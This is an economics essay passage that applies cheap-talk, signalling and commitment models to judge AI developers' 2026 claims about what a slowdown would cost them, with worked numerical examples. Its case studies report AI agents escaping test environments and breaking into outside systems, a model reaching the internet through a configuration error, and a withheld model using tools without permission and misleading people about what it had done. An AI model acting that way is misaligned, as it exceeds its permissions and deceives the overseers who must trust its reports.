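Many developers will have some reason to exaggerate, but only up to a point. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much such a speaker can convey. In a simple version of the model, the developer's true cost *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After hearing the developer's claim, the counterpart grants relief, such as extra time to comply with a test, equal to its best estimate of *t*. The developer would like *t* + *b*, and both sides know *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the relief it wants and the relief granted, so the developer dislikes getting far too much as well as too little.

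Exact claims cannot be credible here. If the counterpart believed them, a developer with a cost of 0.30 would claim 0.30 + *b*. If the counterpart subtracted *b* from every claim, the developer would claim 0.30 + 2*b*, and so on.

Now suppose the developer can only say "low", "medium" or "high", and each word covers a range of costs. The counterpart grants the midpoint of the range. For these claims to be truthful, a developer whose cost lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between them. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be three boundaries in a row. The developer at *y* wants *y* + *b*, which must then be halfway between the midpoints of the two ranges on either side:

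*y* + *b* = ½ [(*x* + *y*)/2 + (*y* + *z*)/2]

This rearranges to *z* − *y* = (*y* − *x*) + 4*b*, so each range is 4*b* wider than the one below it. If the lowest of *N* ranges has width *w*, the widths add up to *Nw* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. Since *w* must be positive, 2*bN*(*N* − 1) must be less than 1. When *b* is 0.05, this expression is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the developer can make at most three different claims.

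| Claim | True cost | Relief |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A developer with a cost of 0.45 would like relief of 0.50. Saying "medium" gets it 0.30, which is 0.20 too little, and saying "high" gets it 0.73, which is 0.23 too much, so it truthfully says "medium". It would exaggerate slightly if it could, but the only exaggeration available is too large to be worthwhile.

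Three vague words are still quite useful. Without them, the counterpart's typical (root mean square) error is 0.29, and with them it is 0.13. The word "high" helps least, because it covers more than half of all possible costs. If *b* rises to 0.1, only two claims survive, and at 0.25 or more the developer can convey nothing. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that equilibria of this kind exist, and supplied a correct one. The theorem stands.)

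In practice, whether a bare statement can be believed depends largely on whether the developer could get more relief than it wants. A developer always wants more money, so its word can't be relied on in the running example. It may not always want more time or a broader exemption from a test. If it wants the testing regime to succeed, or expects its rivals to demand whatever exemption it gets, it may want slightly more relief than it needs but not much more. OpenAI's phrase "a real competitive cost" could be an honest but vague claim of this kind, though a company with nothing to report could have used the same phrase.

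### Which restraint, rather than how much

Negotiators may also learn more if they talk about several things at once. *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2026) studies a buyer and a seller who talk before the seller posts her prices. It proves that talk can't make either side better off if the seller has only one good to sell.

In one of their examples, the good costs the seller either $0 or $40 and is worth $100, $50 or $10 to the buyer. The buyer offers to say "A" if his value is $100 or $10 and "B" if it is $50, so that the seller can set her price accordingly. Both would gain on average if he did as he promised. But if his value is $50, he gains nothing by saying "B", because he then pays exactly $50, and he can expect to gain $24 by saying "A". The seller foresees this, so she ignores what he says.

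Bare statements work better in their car showroom example. A dealer has one car, either red or blue. The buyer says which colour he prefers before he learns which one she has. Half the buyers would pay up to $40 for their favourite colour and won't take the other. The rest would pay up to $48 for their favourite and $46 for the other. If the buyer says nothing, the dealer charges $46. If he names a colour, she charges $40 when the car matches and $46 when it doesn't. No buyer does better by naming the wrong colour. The dealer's expected profit rises from $8 to $9, and the buyer's expected gain rises from $0.50 to $2.

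Suppose a government would be equally happy with a three-month pause or a longer testing programme, and would give the same concession for either. The developer then has every reason to say truthfully which one costs it less, although the government still won't learn how large either cost is. If the government gives a larger concession for whichever restraint the developer calls expensive, the developer has a reason to lie.

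Several developers together may also reveal more than one would alone. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, finds that bare statements can convey much more with several informed speakers and more than one issue. Rival labs buy similar chips and hire similar engineers, so each knows something about the others' costs.

### Admitting eagerness

Negotiators often pretend to be reluctant to get better terms, but they risk the other side giving up. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, show that this risk can make talk informative. A party that would gain a lot from a deal may admit that it is keen, and accept worse terms, to keep the talks going, while a party that would gain little prefers to hold out for better terms.

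In the running example, a 4-month pause is worth 16 units to the counterpart and costs the developer 4 or 8. Suppose the developer has some bargaining power and receives its supposed cost plus a quarter of the net value the counterpart thinks the deal creates. A developer that admits it is keen (and so has low costs) gets 7 units, leaving the counterpart with 9. One that claims to be reluctant gets 10, leaving 6. There is also a 60% chance, which the developer can't rule out, that the counterpart has another use for its concessions worth 8 units. If so, the counterpart will stay for a developer that says it is keen but leave one that says it is reluctant.

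The low-cost developer gains 3 units for certain by admitting it is keen. If it pretends to be reluctant, it has a 40% chance of gaining 6, an average of 2.4, so it tells the truth. The high-cost developer would lose a unit on the deal for keen developers, so it tells the truth too. If the chance of the counterpart leaving were below one half, the low-cost developer would pretend to be reluctant, and the counterpart would learn nothing.

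Online sellers seem to behave this way. *Cheap Talk, Round Numbers, and the Economics of Negotiation*, which draws on millions of bargaining interactions, compares items listed at multiples of $100 with items listed at precise prices nearby. The round-number listings received offers 5–8% lower, but the offers came 6 to 11 days sooner and the items were 3–5% more likely to sell. The researchers attribute this to impatient sellers using round numbers to show that they will take less.

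Heads of government sometimes take this risk too, as Khrushchev did in 1962 when he offered Kennedy a few inspections a year on Soviet territory. The AI companies' public calls for a slowdown do not yet meet the same standard, because no company is known to have accepted worse terms as a result of making one.

### Rivals, regulators and investors at once

So far the developer has had one listener. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons 1989) considers a speaker who knows which of two things is true and talks to two listeners, each of whom then does something that affects the speaker. The speaker gains or loses when a listener believes the truth rather than the opposite, and the amount can depend on the listener and on which thing is true. The speaker can be credible with one listener in private if, whichever thing is true, having that listener believe it does not leave the speaker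 worse off. The speaker can be credible in public if, whichever thing is true, the gains and losses from the two listeners add up to zero or more.

The same addition works for three audiences. The numbers below are invented, for a developer whose cost is either high or low.

| True cost | Regulators | Investors | Rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | +5 | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| Low | −3 | +4 | +1 | +2 |

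If only regulators were listening, a low-cost developer would claim a high cost to get relief. If only investors were listening, a high-cost developer would claim a low cost to support its share price, and it would tell rivals the same thing to persuade them that slowing down is affordable. When regulators, investors and rivals all hear the same statement, the developer does best to tell the truth, whether its cost is high or low. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. They suggest that it may apply to a firm whose statements about its profits reach both a union and its bond-rating agencies.

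The result depends on the developer's stakes varying with its true cost. In the table, relief is worth more to a developer that really bears the high cost, which seems plausible. If relief and the good opinion of investors and rivals were each worth 4 units whatever the true cost, both totals would be zero, and a slight change in either value would make one type lie. A share offering could make the high-cost developer lie. If it raised the value of investors' good opinion to that developer from 3 units to 6, the developer's total would be −2, and it would tell everyone that its cost was low. Public assurances that restraint would cost a company little therefore deserve less weight shortly before it sells shares.

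An extra audience can also make a developer lie when it would have been honest in private. Suppose a developer's engineers and a regulator's engineers are discussing which tests are feasible, and a wrong answer would waste everyone's time. Honesty is worth 2 units to the developer, whether its costs are high or low. If investors are listening too, a high-cost developer that tells the truth loses 3 units with them, so it is better off lying. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and suggest that fully public treaty negotiations might consist of nothing but posturing for the same reason. Private talks aren't always more honest, though, because a low-cost developer would still be tempted to lie in a private conversation about how much relief it should get.

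In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener separately would also be honest with both together. This may not hold in richer settings. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed three types of speaker instead of two and found cases where talk can inform listeners in private but no public statement is credible. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, report that adding a second listener in the laboratory clearly changed communication between the speaker and the first.

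A developer may prefer to say nothing. Suppose that without any information regulators would act as if the cost were high, to be safe, while investors and rivals would act as if it were low. A high-cost developer that stays silent then gets 5 units from regulators and loses nothing with investors and rivals, compared with 1 unit in total if it is honest. A low-cost developer also gets 5 units by staying silent, compared with 2 if it is honest. Farrell and Gibbons give the similar example of a boss with one promotion to offer, who keeps two candidates in the firm by not telling either who will get it. This may partly explain why AI developers' statements about cost in 2026 contained so few figures, though a company that had never estimated the cost would also have given none.

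### Statements against interest and the public record

A statement that would hurt the speaker if believed is usually more credible than one that would help. For example, if a developer asking for concessions says that a pause would cost it little, the listener can believe it, because a developer with high costs would weaken its case by claiming low ones. But the listener has to know the speaker's interests, and with AI developers those are often the point in dispute.

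In June 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory testing of advanced models and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fell short. The statement may have served Anthropic's interest, even though a chief executive who asks for state power over his own products seems to be speaking against it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse the company of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

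A public record helps listeners compare what a developer told one audience with what it told another, or with what it said a year earlier. The record discourages lying only if the developer benefits from a reputation for honesty. In the original version of the running example, that reputation is worth nothing because the counterpart pays an honest developer exactly its cost.

If the developer receives a quarter of the value, as in the earlier version, but the counterpart never leaves, a low-cost developer that poses as reluctant gains 6 units instead of 3. An honest developer gains 3 or 2 units per negotiation, 2.5 on average. Suppose a liar has an even chance of getting caught, after which nobody will deal with it again. Lying then leaves the developer worse off if it expects at least three more negotiations. If the chance of getting caught is only one in ten, it needs to expect more than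 twelve. Claims about cost are hard to disprove, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth for AI developers.

Publicity has risks too. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, model two groups that meet repeatedly and can send each other costly private reassurances, which occasionally leak. A leak can lead to permanent trust if the reassurance succeeded, or permanent distrust if it failed. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov prefer private channels unless the public can be relied on to treat one success as a reason to start afresh. They also cite a study of documents from the Berlin Crisis, which found that leaders often believed private statements more than public ones.

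### How people talk in experiments

These models assume that people lie whenever they benefit from it, but laboratory subjects are more honest. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) had buyers and sellers talk before each submitted a price for a good. Neither side knew what the good was worth to the other, and they traded only if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's.

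In this kind of game, strategic bidding prevents some worthwhile deals. If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are both equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the most efficient equilibrium produces a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, which captures 84% of the possible gains. Valley and colleagues found that players who could talk did better than any equilibrium allows, especially when they talked face to face. Many pairs agreed on a single price that reflected both valuations, instead of each side shading its own bid as theory predicts. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman compared face-to-face conversation, written messages and no communication to examine how talking achieves this.

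Farrell and Rabin took an early version of the Valley result as a sign that some people tell the truth even when they have reason to lie. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Sobel and Crawford's model more directly. As the model predicts, speakers conveyed less when their interests were further from the listener's. But speakers' messages were more informative, and listeners relied on them more, than even the model's most informative equilibrium predicts.

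It is unclear how much of this honesty would carry over to AI negotiations. The subjects spoke for themselves with modest sums at stake, while a developer has enormous sums at stake and its statements may pass through lawyers and press officers. The experiments give some reason to expect more honesty from two executives talking in person than from an exchange of essays. They give less reason to trust any particular claim, because many people may still lie even when average honesty is higher than predicted.

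### Two readings of the 2026 calls for a slowdown

People disagreed about why the AI companies asked for a slowdown. Some took the calls as sincere warnings from people who know the technology well. Others thought the companies wanted to win rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow, as David Sacks alleged, or to look powerful and responsible before selling shares. Anthropic's October prospectus made the second motive more plausible. The company's June appeals came more than four months earlier, but companies prepare for a listing well in advance, so the timing proves little.

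AI companies' calls for a joint slowdown are weak evidence of what they would do. Farrell and Rabin point out that in a prisoner's dilemma, a player who proposes mutual restraint wants the other to hold back whatever he plans to do himself, and has no reason to keep his own promise. Cooperation is more feasible in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where joint pacing can hold at some levels of danger once both firms expect it. But a lab that meant to race would still want its rivals to slow down, so its proposal would sound the same as a sincere one. Farrell and Rabin suspect that talk often helps in such cases anyway. They add that an invitation to cooperate would be self-signalling, meaning that a player would want it believed only if he intended to cooperate, if whoever broke the agreement ended up much worse off than with no agreement.

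The commercial reading also has a problem, because investors who expected a slowdown would presumably expect slower growth and pay less for the shares. So a call for a slowdown helps to sell shares only if investors doubt that it will happen, or think the new rules will hurt competitors more. Amodei's September essay could have reassured investors. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, quotes him as writing "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and also that "progress will still seem fast". Someone trying to please both regulators and investors might write this, but so might someone who honestly wants a moderate slowdown.

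A listener should therefore not change their mind much on hearing such a call. Suppose they think the company is equally likely to be sincere or positioning itself, and that the chance of it making the call is 90% if it is sincere and 70% if it is positioning itself. Hearing the call should raise their confidence that the company is sincere from 50% to only about 56%.

Later events could give better evidence of which reading is right. If Anthropic issued the warning to sell shares, it should lose interest in a slowdown after its listing. If the warning was sincere, Anthropic should keep asking for a slowdown even when shareholders complain, accept limits that fall mainly on the leading developers, and tell legislators the same things in private as it says in public. A company seeking protection from competitors should prefer rules with high fixed costs and resist exemptions for small developers.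 A refusal to slow down unilaterally would not show which reading is right, because a sincere company could also decide that it would lose too much by doing so.

In November, Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. This proposal is hard to classify. The wait would mainly burden the leading labs, which fits a sincere warning, but it would also slow any rival trying to overtake them.

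Whether Anthropic is sincere or self-interested, it would want rivals and legislators to think restraint is affordable. The dispute over its motives therefore shouldn't change how much we discount its assurances that a slowdown would cost little.

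## Costly acts as evidence

A developer that cannot convince people by talking can try an expensive act instead. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used the example of job applicants to work out when this succeeds. An employer can't see which applicants are able, but if able people find studying easier, a hard enough degree is worth the effort only to them. The employer can then treat the degree as evidence of ability, even if it teaches nothing useful.

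The degree separates the applicants because it is harder for one type to earn than the other. Any costly signal depends on such a difference, which matters more than the size of the expense. If a developer gives $100 million to safety research, the gift shows that it had the money. The gift is evidence of what a pause would cost only if a developer with a different cost would have found the gift harder to make, or had less to gain from it.

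### Proving that restraint is cheap

Suppose a developer wants its rivals to believe that restraint costs it little, because they would then be more willing to join. Convincing them is worth 3 units to the developer, whatever its true cost. To convince them, it pauses alone, which costs a low-cost developer 1 unit a month and a high-cost developer 2. The table shows what each type would gain if the pause convinced its rivals.

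| Length of pause | Low-cost developer | High-cost developer | Who would pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 1 | Both |
| 2 months | 1 | −1 | Only the low-cost developer |
| 4 months | −1 | −5 | Neither |

Dividing 3 by each developer's monthly cost gives the longest pause it would accept to win 3 units, which is 1.5 months for a high-cost developer and 3 months for a low-cost one. Any pause between 1.5 and 3 months therefore separates the two types. The low-cost developer would choose the shortest pause that works, losing about 1.5 units to prove what it could simply have stated if people trusted it.

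A listener needs to know how much the developer wants to convince people. If an approaching share sale or a vote in Congress raised the value of doing so from 3 units to 6, the longest pause each type would accept would double. A two-month pause would then be worthwhile for both types, so it wouldn't show which type the developer was. The two possible costs must also be far enough apart for a listener to tell the types apart in practice. If they were 1.9 and 2 units a month, only a pause of between 1.5 and about 1.6 months would separate the types, and no listener knows the numbers that precisely.

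Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China". Chinese officials may suspect that Washington wants China to slow down while American companies race ahead. An American pause could in principle be evidence against this, because a country planning to race would lose more by pausing than one that wanted a joint slowdown. But the pause would have to be long, because if the American lead is six to twelve months, as Amodei estimates, a country that meant to race could pause for a few weeks and still be ahead.

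### Proving that restraint is expensive

A developer that wants larger concessions has to prove that the agreement would cost it a lot. Pausing won't prove this, because a pause would cost a low-cost developer less. The developer needs to do something that would hurt a low-cost developer more, and the obvious choice is to refuse terms or let the talks drag on. A low-cost developer gains more from any given deal, so it loses more by waiting for it.

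In one version of the running example, a low-cost developer gains 3 units if it admits its cost and 6 if the counterpart believes its cost is high. A high-cost developer gains 2. Suppose holding out shrinks both sides' gains by the same proportion, perhaps because developers meanwhile build some of the models a pause would have prevented.

Holding out is convincing evidence of high costs only once it has destroyed half the value of the deal. Until then, a low-cost developer would also rather wait for what is left of the 6 units than take 3 immediately. Once half the value is gone, the high-cost developer gets 1 unit instead of 2, and the counterpart gets 3 instead of 6. Together they lose 4 of the 8 units the agreement was worth to them, and the counterpart bears most of that loss.

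If the deal loses 10% of its remaining value each month, proving the claim by waiting takes more than six months. At 20%, it takes just over three. Settling immediately for a smaller deal would waste less. With a two-month pause for 5 units, each type of developer gains as much as it would by waiting, but the counterpart keeps 5 units instead of 3 because it values the first months of a pause most. A later section discusses how a counterpart can design such terms.

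A developer's refusal of an offer is evidence about its costs only if a low-cost developer would have gained by accepting it. In the original version of the example, a low-cost developer loses nothing by turning down 5 units for 5 months, so its refusal is no more informative than a statement.

Even an expensive delay is hard to interpret. The developer may be holding out because restraint would cost it a lot, because it has plenty of cash and expects better terms from the next Congress, or because it prefers to have no agreement while it is ahead.

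### Costs paid at once and costs paid later

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signals. One is sinking costs, as when a government mobilises its army and bears the expense immediately, whether or not it goes on to fight. The other is tying hands, as when a government makes a public threat that will hurt it only if it backs down. A pause mostly sinks costs, while a promise can tie hands by making it more damaging to back down. The next section discusses promises.

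A developer that lost two weeks of training to a past pause cannot recover them whether or not it pauses again, so the loss does not change what it will want to do next. The pause is useful only as evidence about what kind of developer would accept such a loss. That evidence also goes out of date, because a company that was willing to wait when it was four months ahead may be less willing when it is one month ahead.

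CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) and added two further categories.

| Category | When the sender pays | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it backs down | Public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing requirements, testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time, in the future | Continuing verification, accounting for chips in data centres |
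| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some later | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

The categories are based on when the sender incurs the cost, not on whether the cost differs between types of sender, so a signal in any category can fail Spence's condition. A registration fee, for example, costs every developer the same, regardless of how much each would lose in a pause.

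One of the study's examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot, Claude. Anthropic had a version before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 but did not release Claude until March 2023. CSET counted the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost and thought the delay made its safety commitments more credible. That may be right, but waiting cost less for a young company with no established product to defend. The delay is therefore poor evidence of what waiting would cost Anthropic now that investors value it at more than a trillion dollars. CSET cautions that companies may think about such costs differently from governments, and that not all signals are intentional.

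### OpenAI's pauses and the model it withheld

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. The first pause came after its agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided project by project what could resume. The second was a two-week halt in reinforcement learning, which it announced in August.

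OpenAI also held back its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August and delayed parts of the development and release of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued. The loss was therefore much smaller than two weeks of the company's whole output.

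The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Training of the most capable models stopped for 11 days, until 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

During this pause OpenAI also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model failed safety tests, including some on honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that the model had tried to use a tool or service without permission and was more inclined to mislead people about what it had done. Origo adds that OpenAI may train later models from the same base. If so, OpenAI lost a product launch but kept much of its investment.

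Outsiders could not watch either pause. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) cites an official who said the White House knew about the delay because OpenAI had volunteered the information. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review and found several weaknesses, but they had not verified the company's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The withheld model is easier to check because anyone can see that it isn't on sale, but outsiders can't see how much it would have earned.

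The pauses and the cancelled launch are weak evidence of how much a developer would lose by holding back. Whether it stood to lose a little or a lot, a developer would want to repair a system that let agents break into other companies, and would hesitate to sell an agent that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did. A pause that lasted longer than the repairs would have been better evidence, because a developer with a lot to lose would have had little reason to continue it. But OpenAI resumed training in October, once it had fixed the flaws that its own tests had found.

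OpenAI may also have had a political motive. In its newsletter *Pacing our model development*, the company asked California to amend SB 53, the state's AI safety law, to require developers to monitor their most capable models during training. OpenAI was already paying for such monitoring, so it would benefit if its rivals had to pay as well. It might also think the requirement is a good idea.

### Anthropic's reassigned engineers and delayed training

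Anthropic took its first measures before the summer's incidents. In April it paused all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks it trains its models on, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while its product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work by early summer, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

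If each engineer costs the company $1 million a year, reassigning 150 of them for three months cost a little under $40 million. The features they didn't build may have been worth far more, but outsiders can't reliably estimate that. Anthropic's explanation also suggests an ordinary business motive. It had concluded that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and any company would want to protect its most valuable asset, whatever it thought about a slowdown.

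In July Anthropic reported that its models, too, had broken into outside systems during tests. It then suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still suspended at the end of August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that the company disclosed this slowdown only afterwards and said it had needed time to install monitoring. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the suspension to what Anthropic had seen its models learn from their training data. On either account Anthropic was repairing a fault, which a high-cost developer would have done too.

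The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November is a better candidate for a costly signal. The company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him as saying that holding models back had led to "costly delays".

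Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The company also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough to continue. It released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so the delay did not affect what it was selling at the time. The October prospectus makes the delay more likely to be real, since false statements to investors carry legal risk, but it doesn't show how much the delay cost.

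Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, from which Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see a six-week delay as a cost. The rise is weak evidence of this, because index funds had to buy the shares that day and anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about a delay of more than a month.

A longer delay attracted less attention. According to the same post, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead. If so, this is stronger evidence than the six-week delay, because it lasted longer and rivals might have overtaken the model in the meantime. However, a company that feared lawsuits over a model capable of cyberattacks would also have waited, even if waiting shrank its lead.

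### Acts that a developer had to take

The most serious objection to treating these acts as signals is that security failures or legal exposure forced developers into them. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed between July and September that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* reports that news of OpenAI's agents going beyond their tasks on US government websites also came out shortly before the company's September pause. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and each of them might sue.

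A pause does not show whether a developer's costs are high or low if continuing would have brought lawsuits or a government order, because a high-cost developer would have paused too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the company's August pause and described pacing as labs giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety bars, by choice or because they have to. Whether the company chose to pause or had to may not matter much for safety, but a negotiator estimating its costs needs to know.

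A forced pause can still reveal an upper limit on what the developer expected it to cost, because the developer chose it over the alternative. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) points out that a company's visible acts can inform others whether or not it meant them to. Suppose a developer thought that continuing to train carried a 10% chance of another break-in, which would cost it $5 billion in damages and lost customers. If it paused to avoid this, it must have expected the pause to cost less than $500 million. An outsider who can estimate the danger the developer faced can therefore estimate the most it expected to lose by pausing.

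If a government had ordered the pause, the developer would have made no such comparison, but outsiders could still see afterwards whether customers had left or rivals had overtaken it. A company that has stopped some of its training for two weeks without obvious damage will find it hard to claim that another such pause would ruin it. That claim would be even harder to make about a joint pause of the same length and scope, which would harm it less.

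The September pause sets only an upper limit on what pausing cost OpenAI. It cannot confirm OpenAI's claim that the pause was costly, since a company that lost almost nothing would also have paused. The limit also does not apply to much longer pauses. Researchers can spend two weeks on work they had been putting off, and customers may not notice a short delay, but neither is likely to be true of a six-month pause.

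Comparing companies could be more informative than studying any one of them. If two developers had similar break-ins and one stopped for much longer than its repairs required, that developer probably either had less to lose by stopping or was more worried about the risk. The comparison would need records of what each company stopped and when its repairs were ready, and so far most of the dates come from the companies themselves.

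## Commitments that bind the speaker

A developer that has paused before is still free to do as it likes next month, whatever the earlier pause proved about it. A commitment device removes some of that freedom by penalizing a party for going back on its word or making it impossible to do so. Negotiators use such devices to make a promise of restraint believable, as when a developer agrees to forfeit $5 billion if it trains a new model during a pause. They also use them to get better terms by giving up the power to accept worse ones.

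### Binding oneself to refuse

The low-cost developer in the running example can't convince anyone that a four-month pause would cost it 8 units, because the true figure is 4. But it can make 8 its reservation price by signing a contract with a third party under which it loses 10 units if it accepts less than 8 for the pause. It would then rather have no deal than take 7. The counterpart values the pause at 16, so it does better to pay 8 than to walk away, even if it knows the pause would cost the developer only 4.

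The economist Thomas Schelling described this tactic in 1956. His example was a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, he can show the seller the bet and truthfully say that paying more is no longer worth it to him. The tactic works only if the seller learns of the bet in time and the buyer can't quietly cancel it.

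Governments can get a similar effect from ratification. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, so an American negotiator can say that he would gladly concede a point but the Senate would not. Robert Putnam, who analysed such negotiations in 1988, called the range of deals that could win approval at home a negotiator's "win-set". A small win-set helps a negotiator to hold out for better terms, but if it is too small, no deal satisfies both countries. Negotiators also have reason to exaggerate the opposition at home. (Japan's delegates in 1921 had secret instructions that allowed them to concede more than they admitted, as a later section describes.)

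A negotiator's promises are less reliable when a legislature can block them. Putnam pointed out that a government can agree in good faith and then fail to deliver because its legislature refuses. An American president who tells Beijing that Congress would never accept a long pause may get a shorter one, but he also gives Beijing a reason to doubt that Congress would accept even that.

A company can also claim that its shareholders forbid a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to make that argument because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Before its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI also announced that its governance would require its mission to always guide safety decisions, which would make it hard to argue later that shareholders forbid a pause on safety grounds.

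A more serious danger is that both sides bind themselves to incompatible demands. The economist Vincent Crawford showed in 1982 how this can happen even when a deal would benefit both sides. In a simplified version of his model, a four-month pause creates 12 units of net value, which the parties split evenly if neither binds itself. Each can try to bind itself to accept no less than 9. Each attempt has a 40% chance of holding, and if it fails, the party can back down without penalty.

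If neither party tries to commit itself, each expects 6 units. If only one tries, it expects 7.2. If the other party is also trying, it expects about 5.0 by trying and 4.8 by not trying. Each party therefore does better by trying, regardless of what it expects the other to do. When both try, however, each expects less than 6 units, and there is a 16% chance that both attempts hold and no pause happens. If an attempt were more likely than not to hold, a party that knew the other was trying would do better not to try, so each would hurry to be first.

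Washington and Beijing could get into this position fairly easily. Congress might forbid any slowdown that China had not joined, while Chinese leaders publicly ruled out joining until the United States lifted its chip controls. Each side would have made its refusal more credible, but neither could back down without political damage at home.

### How large a forfeit has to be

The first use of commitment is to make a promise believable, which requires a penalty that outweighs the temptation to break it. Suppose a developer deposits a bond *B* with a neutral party and loses it if an inspector finds that the developer trained during a pause. Let *G* be what the developer would gain by cheating and *d* the chance of detection. If the developer keeps the gain even when caught, cheating is worth *G* − *dB* on average, so the bond must be at least *G*/*d* to remove the incentive to cheat.

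Inspectors may also mistakenly take an honest developer's bond. If the chance of this is *f*, an honest developer loses *fB* on average, and the bond must be at least *G*/(*d* − *f*) to deter cheating. The table is based on an assumed gain from cheating, *G*, of $500 million.

| Chance of detection | Bond needed if inspectors never accuse wrongly | Bond needed if they accuse wrongly 5% of the time | Honest developer's expected loss in the second case |
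|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $556 million | $588 million | $29 million |
| 50% | $1 billion | $1.1 billion | $56 million |
| 10% | $5 billion | $10 billion | $500 million |

In the bottom row, an honest developer expects to lose as much through false accusations as a cheat would gain, so it would be foolish to sign without good compensation. Better detection helps more than a larger bond. It also helps to make a developer caught cheating delete the model it trained, because the developer then keeps the gain only if it isn't caught. With no false accusations, this rule lowers the minimum bond to *G*(1 − *d*)/*d*, which is half the bond needed without the rule when the chance of detection is 50%.

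Only the developer knows how much it would gain from cheating, too, and that gain is probably largest for developers with the highest safety costs. A cautious counterpart would therefore make the bond large enough to deter a developer with the largest plausible gain. A developer's willingness to post such a bond is evidence that it means to comply, because a compliant developer risks only a mistaken finding and some lost interest, while a cheating one would lose the bond with probability *d*. Refusal is harder to interpret, since an honest developer may distrust the inspectors or lack the cash.

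Bonds can't deter every violation. If a developer valued two secret months of training at $200 billion and expected a 10% chance of detection, the bond would have to be at least $2 trillion, which no AI company could raise. A counterpart that makes its concessions in instalments and stops when it finds a violation gets some of the effect of a bond without asking for a deposit.

### Who enforces a promise, and how developers get out of it

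| Device | What triggers it | Who enforces it | How a developer escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The developer's own judgement that it has reached some threshold | Staff, customers and the press | It revises the pledge or denies reaching the threshold |
| Bond | An inspector's finding | Whoever holds the money | It hides the violation or gives up the money |
| Contract or licence | A breach of the terms | A court, an arbitrator or the licensing agency | It pays damages or moves the work outside the terms |
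| Statute | Conduct that the law defines | A regulator and the courts | It lobbies for repeal or lenient enforcement, or moves abroad |
| Board or charter duty | A decision that conflicts with the duty | Directors, and sometimes a state attorney general | The board reinterprets or amends the duty |
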